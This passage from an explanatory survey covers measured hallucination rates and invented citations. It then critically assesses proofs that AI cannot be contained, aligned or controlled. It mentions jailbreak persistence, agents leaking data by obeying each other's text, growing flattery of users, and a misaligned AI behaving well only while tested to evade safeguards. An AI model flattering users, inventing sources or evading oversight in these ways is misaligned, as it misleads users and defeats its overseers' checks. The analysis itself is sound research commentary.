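No threshold can separate those falsehoods from the facts because their scores are identical. Requiring more confidence before the model answers either changes nothing or makes it refuse everything. If the model uses its memory in some other way, a stricter threshold can reduce hallucinations, but only if the model also rejects more true facts or uses more memory.

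Guo and Li found roughly this pattern in practice. They trained small networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters, and some false strings received scores as high as the true ones. They also trained an existing model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 10,000 identification numbers or book numbers. By their measure, it stored 14% to 22% more information than the theoretical minimum for its error rates. Its earlier training helped it learn faster but didn't noticeably improve the trade-off between information stored and errors.

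Guo and Li prove that a model needs unlimited memory to reject every falsehood without also rejecting every fact, but the theorem assumes that the number of possible falsehoods grows without limit. For a fixed number, the memory needed is finite. An exact list of 10,000 thirteen-digit numbers takes about 31 bits per number, which is a small amount for a model with billions of parameters. Guo and Li respond that training gives random facts only a small part of a model's memory, because learning language and reasoning reduces its prediction errors much more. That is plausible, but it depends on how developers train models, which could change.

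The theorem also explains why searching helps. A model that looks up a phone number doesn't have to store it, so its memory no longer limits it. The theorem is probably best understood as a reason not to rely on a model's memory for obscure facts, even when the model seems confident.

### Hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience in November 2025. It asks 6,000 factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, and lets models abstain. Its main score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5. It also reports a hallucination rate:

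wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly.

Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right, gets 21 wrong and abstains from 479. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it didn't get right, which is 21/500, or 4.2%. This rate means little without the model's accuracy, because it doesn't measure how often the model misleads its users. A model with 900 right answers, 50 wrong ones and 50 abstentions has a rate of 50%, although it answers only 5% of all the questions wrongly. A model with 100 right answers, 38 wrong ones and 862 abstentions also has a rate of 4.2%, but few people would find it useful.

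In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered a little over half of the questions correctly, more than its rivals, but had a hallucination rate of 88%. It gave wrong answers to about 41% of all the questions and rarely abstained. Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku was much more cautious, with a hallucination rate of 26%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, had a rate of about 50%.

Reports in November 2026 gave a rate of 4.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. That would be a very large improvement in a year, though the rate doesn't show how many right answers the model lost to achieve it. The limits in the theorems didn't change during that year, so most of the earlier errors must have come from something developers could change. This supports Kalai and colleagues' view that models guess because of how people train and score them. Guo and Li would also expect a rate above zero, but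 the few remaining errors could have many other causes.

### Answers with and without web search

AA-Omniscience uses short questions with short answers. HalluHard, a benchmark that Dongyang Fan and colleagues published in early 2026, is closer to how people use models for difficult work. It consists of 950 conversations about court cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. The model must cite a source for its factual claims, and an automated judge finds each source and checks whether it supports the claim.

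The lowest hallucination rate was still about 30%, from Claude Opus 4.5 with web search. Without web search, the same model's rate was about 60%. These figures aren't comparable with those from AA-Omniscience, because Fan and colleagues chose difficult topics and count a claim as a hallucination if its source doesn't support it. Newer models would probably do better.

Search halved the rate but left many errors of a different kind. A model with a search tool rarely has to invent a source, but it can still misread a real one or attribute claims to it that it doesn't contain. These errors take longer to catch than an invented source because somebody has to read the document. Xu and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to a model with a search tool, and neither Kalai and Vempala's bound nor Guo and Li's memory limit explains an error about a document the model has just opened. Later turns in a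 conversation can also build on earlier mistakes.

### Invented citations

In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and then looked for every work it cited. With GPT-3.5, it had invented 55% of them. Queen and Zou (2026) sent the same prompts to recent models in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, a wider re-test of published findings. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, though some other models still did. In a blog post with the same title, Turner (2026) describes the rate for the leading models as "at or approaching zero".

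Kalai and Vempala's analysis would lead us to expect this, since published works usually appear in many documents, but it doesn't show that they were right about the cause. Developers had an obvious reason to work on such an embarrassing fault, and models may have learned to cite fewer obscure works. Queen and Zou also found that hallucinations in specialised fields and invented names of software packages had declined but not disappeared. This also fits the theory, since facts in specialised fields are more likely to appear only once in the training data.

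Invented references still appear in published work. Fortune (2026) reports on an audit published in The Lancet by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues. Topaz began the audit after an AI tool inserted a fabricated source into his own work without his noticing. The team checked 97 million citations in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found more than 4,000 fabricated references in almost 3,000 papers, or about one paper in 800. This figure counts only the errors that authors, reviewers and editors missed. It isn't a hallucination rate for any model, because nobody knows how many of the authors used one, and many of the papers predate the latest models.

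Hallucinated citations also appear in court filings. Masnick (2026) describes a case from June in which a judge reprimanded lawyers representing the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, for citing nonexistent cases. Their corrected brief also contained fake cases. Stories like this don't show that current models invent cases often. Lawyers file a great many documents, some use old or free models, and even a model that got one citation in a thousand wrong would produce a steady supply of such stories. People may also check the models' work less carefully as the models improve.

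A made-up court case is one of the easier hallucinations to catch, because a program can look up every citation in a legal database before a lawyer files the brief. This check works no matter how often the model hallucinates. It would not catch a brief that misdescribes a real case, so a lawyer would still have to read the cases.

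## Re-tests of published failures and proofs about alignment as a whole

In November 2026, Queen and Zou re-tested 50 published findings about language models. One was that models invent citations, which the best models have almost stopped doing. The other 49 give some idea of whether such failures usually fade, but they can't settle the larger question of whether people can align AI (make it pursue the goals they intend) or contain it. Several researchers claim to have proved that people can't.

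### Fifty findings re-run on newer models

Queen and Zou, at Stanford University, chose widely cited findings and repeated each experiment on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the effect by model release date and took the line's value on September 30, 2026 as the current effect.

They express the result as a relative effect size, which is 1 if the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 if it has disappeared. A finding has "expired" when a fifth or less of the original effect remains. Suppose a paper reported that a jailbreak worked in 80% of attempts. If the rate on the trend line is now 40%, the relative effect size is 0.5. At 12%, it is 0.15, and the finding has expired.

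| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | miscounting letters, inventing citations, dropping a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | jailbreaks, prompt injection, hallucinations in niche fields, invented software packages |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | models that grade answers favouring their own, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

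The findings that stopped being true held for about 16 months on average, according to *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more* (Gubailovsky, 2026), a Russian news report on the study. Models' tendency to reason too long about simple arithmetic faded within six weeks of publication, while their tendency to describe Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

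More than three quarters of the findings have faded substantially, so jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination are fairly typical. But the expired findings are mostly mistakes that a more capable model no longer makes. The weakened ones include several that Queen and Zou call structural, such as the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to conclude that B is A. This suggests that failures caused by the architecture or by an attacker fade more slowly. The evidence is weak because it rests on a few dozen findings that were grouped after the results were known.

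The study probably understates how strong the attacks are. It replays old prompts, which developers have had months or years to study, whereas a real attacker would write new ones. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well against fixed attacks. The trend lines average over many models, but an attacker can choose the weakest one, and the models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* differed enormously in how much they cost to jailbreak. Even an "expired" jailbreak with a 12% success rate would have a 72% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts.

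Replaying old prompts is a fairer test of hallucination than of failures that involve an attacker. Some of the improvement may still come from training on famous examples, such as counting the r's in "strawberry".

All 50 findings are observations, so the study can't test a proof. But it is a reason to be cautious about calling a problem unsolvable because current models fail at it, since that kind of evidence has often gone out of date in under two years.

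### Why no program can check every other program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, drew their conclusion from computability theory, and a journal published the final version in 2021. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program that a general-purpose computer can run, on inputs that may be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would then require simulating what it will do, which they argue is infeasible in theory as well as in practice. The central argument reduces the problem to Turing's halting problem:

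1. Suppose that a checker can read any program and always determine correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program P, and ask whether P ever stops.
3. Write a program Q that simulates P in isolation, so that the simulation affects nothing outside, and does something harmful as soon as P stops.
4. If P stops, Q does harm. If P never stops, Q goes on simulating it forever and harms nobody.
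5. The checker's verdict on Q therefore reveals whether P stops.
6. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

The proof is sound, but it has little to do with superintelligence. It also applies to an ordinary laptop. With enough memory, a laptop can run any program, so no checker can determine for every program whether running it would do harm. People manage this risk by running software from sources they trust and limiting what each program can access.

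As with virus detection, the theorem also doesn't rule out a checker whose only mistakes are false alarms. It doesn't rule out physical containment either. A computer with no network connection, whose output nobody reads or acts on, can do very little to the outside world whatever it computes. It would also be nearly useless, so the practical question is how much useful work people can get from a system under restrictions they can enforce. Brcic and Yampolskiy list uncontainability as proved and the related claim that people couldn't interrupt such a system as unproved.

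### Building systems that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept this kind of argument and apply it to alignment. They divide the problem into outer alignment, which means specifying the right goal, and inner alignment, which means getting the system to pursue it. To isolate inner alignment, they assume that there is a "judge", a program that correctly decides from an AI's input and output whether the output is acceptable.

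Even with a perfect judge, no algorithm can determine for every AI whether all its outputs would pass, for the same reason that Cohen's perfect virus detector can't exist.

They reply that developers don't have to check arbitrary systems, because developers choose which ones to build. If developers start from a finite set of parts proven to have a property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it, everything they build will have it too. They can build infinitely many systems this way, although nobody can sort all the remaining programs into aligned and misaligned ones.

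Melo and colleagues mainly apply this to halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, so any finite stack of layers always finishes. If the input also has a fixed size, a computer could in principle try every input and run the judge on each output. The question would then be decidable but still hopeless in practice. A small CIFAR-10 colour image, for example, takes up 24,576 bits, so there are 2^24,576 possible images to try.

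They therefore suggest running the judge on each output as the network produces it. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a standard one that the judge accepts. The complete system then always satisfies the judge, but it needs extra computation and loses some answers.

A language model writes one token after another until it produces a token that marks the end. It might never produce that token, so developers limit the number of tokens. This guarantees that each call to the model stops, but an agent that calls the model in a loop may still run forever. Melo and colleagues would add a counter for the whole agent, or a component that eventually forces it into a final state it can't leave. They want the agent's limit to be small enough for a computer to realistically work through, on the order of 2^80 steps instead of 2^1,000,000, and the final states to be few enough,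 perhaps 32, for human specialists to examine each one.

This is a good answer to the undecidability proof, but it solves a much smaller problem than alignment. Melo and colleagues concede that halting makes alignment decidable but does not ensure it. A system that always halts can still do a great deal of harm before it stops. Nearly all the difficulty is in building the judge, which they assume exists. A judge that examines one output at a time would also miss harm spread across many steps, as filters against jailbreaks do.

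Halting is also unusually easy to preserve. If two programs always stop, running one after the other always stops too. Harmlessness isn't preserved as reliably. Agents that CaMeL protected individually could still leak data when they worked together, because one agent passed on text that another obeyed. So the approach is probably better suited to narrow properties, such as never sending data to an unapproved address, than to alignment as a whole.

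### Yampolskiy's case against full control

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, concludes more broadly in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that people can make AI safer but never 100% safe. He defines the control problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He chooses to consider the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can fully verify and control a program as simple as tic-tac-toe.

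Part of Yampolskiy's case is that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before investing in it, and nobody has shown that AI control is solvable. That is a reasonable complaint about the field, but it doesn't show that control is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that a claim of impossibility covers every possible mind and every possible method, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky also distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility, which is what Yampolskiy aims for, from the everyday meaning, "I can't see any way to do that".

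What he can prove depends on how control is defined. Under "explicit" control, an AI follows orders literally, so a self-driving car told to stop does so even in the middle of a highway. One of his arguments is that no AI can obey the order "Disobey!", because obeying it would mean disobeying it. This shows that nobody can have every order obeyed, but most people would be willing to give up that one. Brcic and Yampolskiy rate the uncontrollability result as not fully rigorous and as holding "under degenerate conditions". Under "delegated" control, the other extreme, the AI decides for itself what is best for people in the long term, which leaves them little control in the ordinary sense.

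His more serious argument is that partial safety isn't enough when a failure could end humanity. Small risks do add up. A system with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 63% chance of causing one over a century. But if the yearly chance is one in a million, the chance over a century is only about 0.01%. A proof that perfect safety is impossible applies to both systems, even though the first is far more dangerous.

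### Whether safe policies have measure zero

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims more than either of these arguments does, offering five "pillars of impossibility". Here, a policy is a rule that determines a system's output for each input.

- Safe policies occupy no volume in the space of possible policies, so training can't find one.
- Verifying that a policy is safe takes an infeasible amount of computation in the worst case.
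- Learning to avoid rare disasters requires more examples of them than anyone can collect.
- The rules of safe behaviour contain more information than a feasible network can store.
- Training that makes a model more capable tends to make it less safe.

The claim about volume is the easiest to test. Yao claims that the safe settings of a network's parameters form a set with "measure zero", meaning it has no volume. For example, a line drawn on a square has no area, so a point chosen at random from the square has zero probability of lying on the line. The theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

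According to the proof sketch, a boundary separates safe parameter settings from unsafe ones, and some small change to the parameters can always take a network across it. The safe settings would therefore contain no solid region, and so have no volume. But a small change can take a network across the boundary only if the network is already close to it.

Suppose a network has one parameter, w. It multiplies an input between 0 and 1 by w and passes the result through a ReLU unit. An output above 1 is harmful, so the network is safe whenever w is at most 1. If we choose w uniformly at random between −2 and 2, the network is safe with probability three quarters. Changing w from 0.5 to 0.51 leaves it safe. The example also meets the condition in Yao's sketch that the safety margin, here 1 − w, must change with the parameters. Requiring the network to tolerate small changes in the input as well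 would lower the limit on w only slightly.

The final step of the proof is also wrong, because a set can contain no solid region and still have nonzero volume. For example, the irrational numbers contain no unbroken interval, because there is a fraction between any two of them. Yet a number chosen at random between 0 and 1 is irrational with probability 1.

Yao's own experiment also contradicts the theorem. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the safety threshold of 1%. Random sampling should have found none if the set of safe policies had measure zero. Yao presents the result as support, and it does show that safe policies were rare in this test, but random guessing would find one in about 269 attempts without any training.

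Even if safe policies had measure zero, training could still find one. Yao argues otherwise by treating training as a one-dimensional path through parameter space. A typical path misses a set that has at least two dimensions fewer than the space, just as two lines in a room usually don't meet. But a set of measure zero can have just one dimension fewer, like a surface that divides a room in two, and any path from one side to the other has to cross it.

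Training moves towards lower error, so it also doesn't follow a typical path. Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, and its error is a² + b². Only one setting, a = b = 0, has no error, and a random guess will never hit it. But if each training step halves both parameters, a network that starts at a = b = 1 is within two millionths of the solution after 20 steps. It never reaches the solution exactly, but that matters only if every other setting is unsafe, no matter how close it is to the solution.

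Yao calculates that sampling the settings of a network with a million parameters densely enough to find a safe one would take about 2^1,000,000 attempts. Settings that make a network write grammatical English are also extremely rare, but developers routinely find them because they don't search at random. Yao begins with the paradox that people use machine learning because they can't list every rule, yet need such a list to create the examples that teach safety. The comparison with grammar applies here too, since language models learned to write grammatically without anyone giving them a complete list of the rules.

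A more modest worry remains, which is that training moves a model towards policies that score well, and those policies can be unsafe. Whether that happens depends on the score and the training examples, so the volume of safe policies matters little.

### Which claims a measurement could support

No experiment could confirm or refute the undecidability results, because they concern all possible programs. Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem would still hold if a superintelligence stayed contained for a decade, and an escape after a week would show only that its particular container had failed.

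Yampolskiy's claim that no advanced AI can be 100% safe is only slightly more testable. A catastrophe would show that one system wasn't safe, but no record of good behaviour can show that a risk is exactly zero. People can only measure an upper limit. After n independent trials without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Yao thinks society will demand a rate of at most one in a billion, which would take about three billion trials to establish. The AI in one of Yao's examples makes 1,000 decisions a second, so it would get through that many in 35 days.

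This works only for failures that people can detect and survive, and only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Yao argues that a capable, misaligned system would look for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, and might behave well only while being tested. If so, three billion good decisions would be poor evidence about the next one. This is a good reason to care about the worst case, but the argument assumes that the system is misaligned, so it can't prove that misalignment is inevitable.

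Measurement could support Yao's claim about training more directly than it could the other claims. At each training step, researchers could calculate which change to a network's parameters would most improve its capability and which would most improve its safety, then check whether the two point in opposite directions. They would first have to agree on a measure of safety. Yao argues only briefly for the claim, saying that capability comes from learning broad patterns while safety depends on sharp exceptions to them. The UK AI Security Institute found only a weak link between a system's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, which is indirect evidence against a strong version of the claim. But the Institute tested whole systems, including filters that developers had added after training, and those filters could hide a loss of safety in the models themselves.
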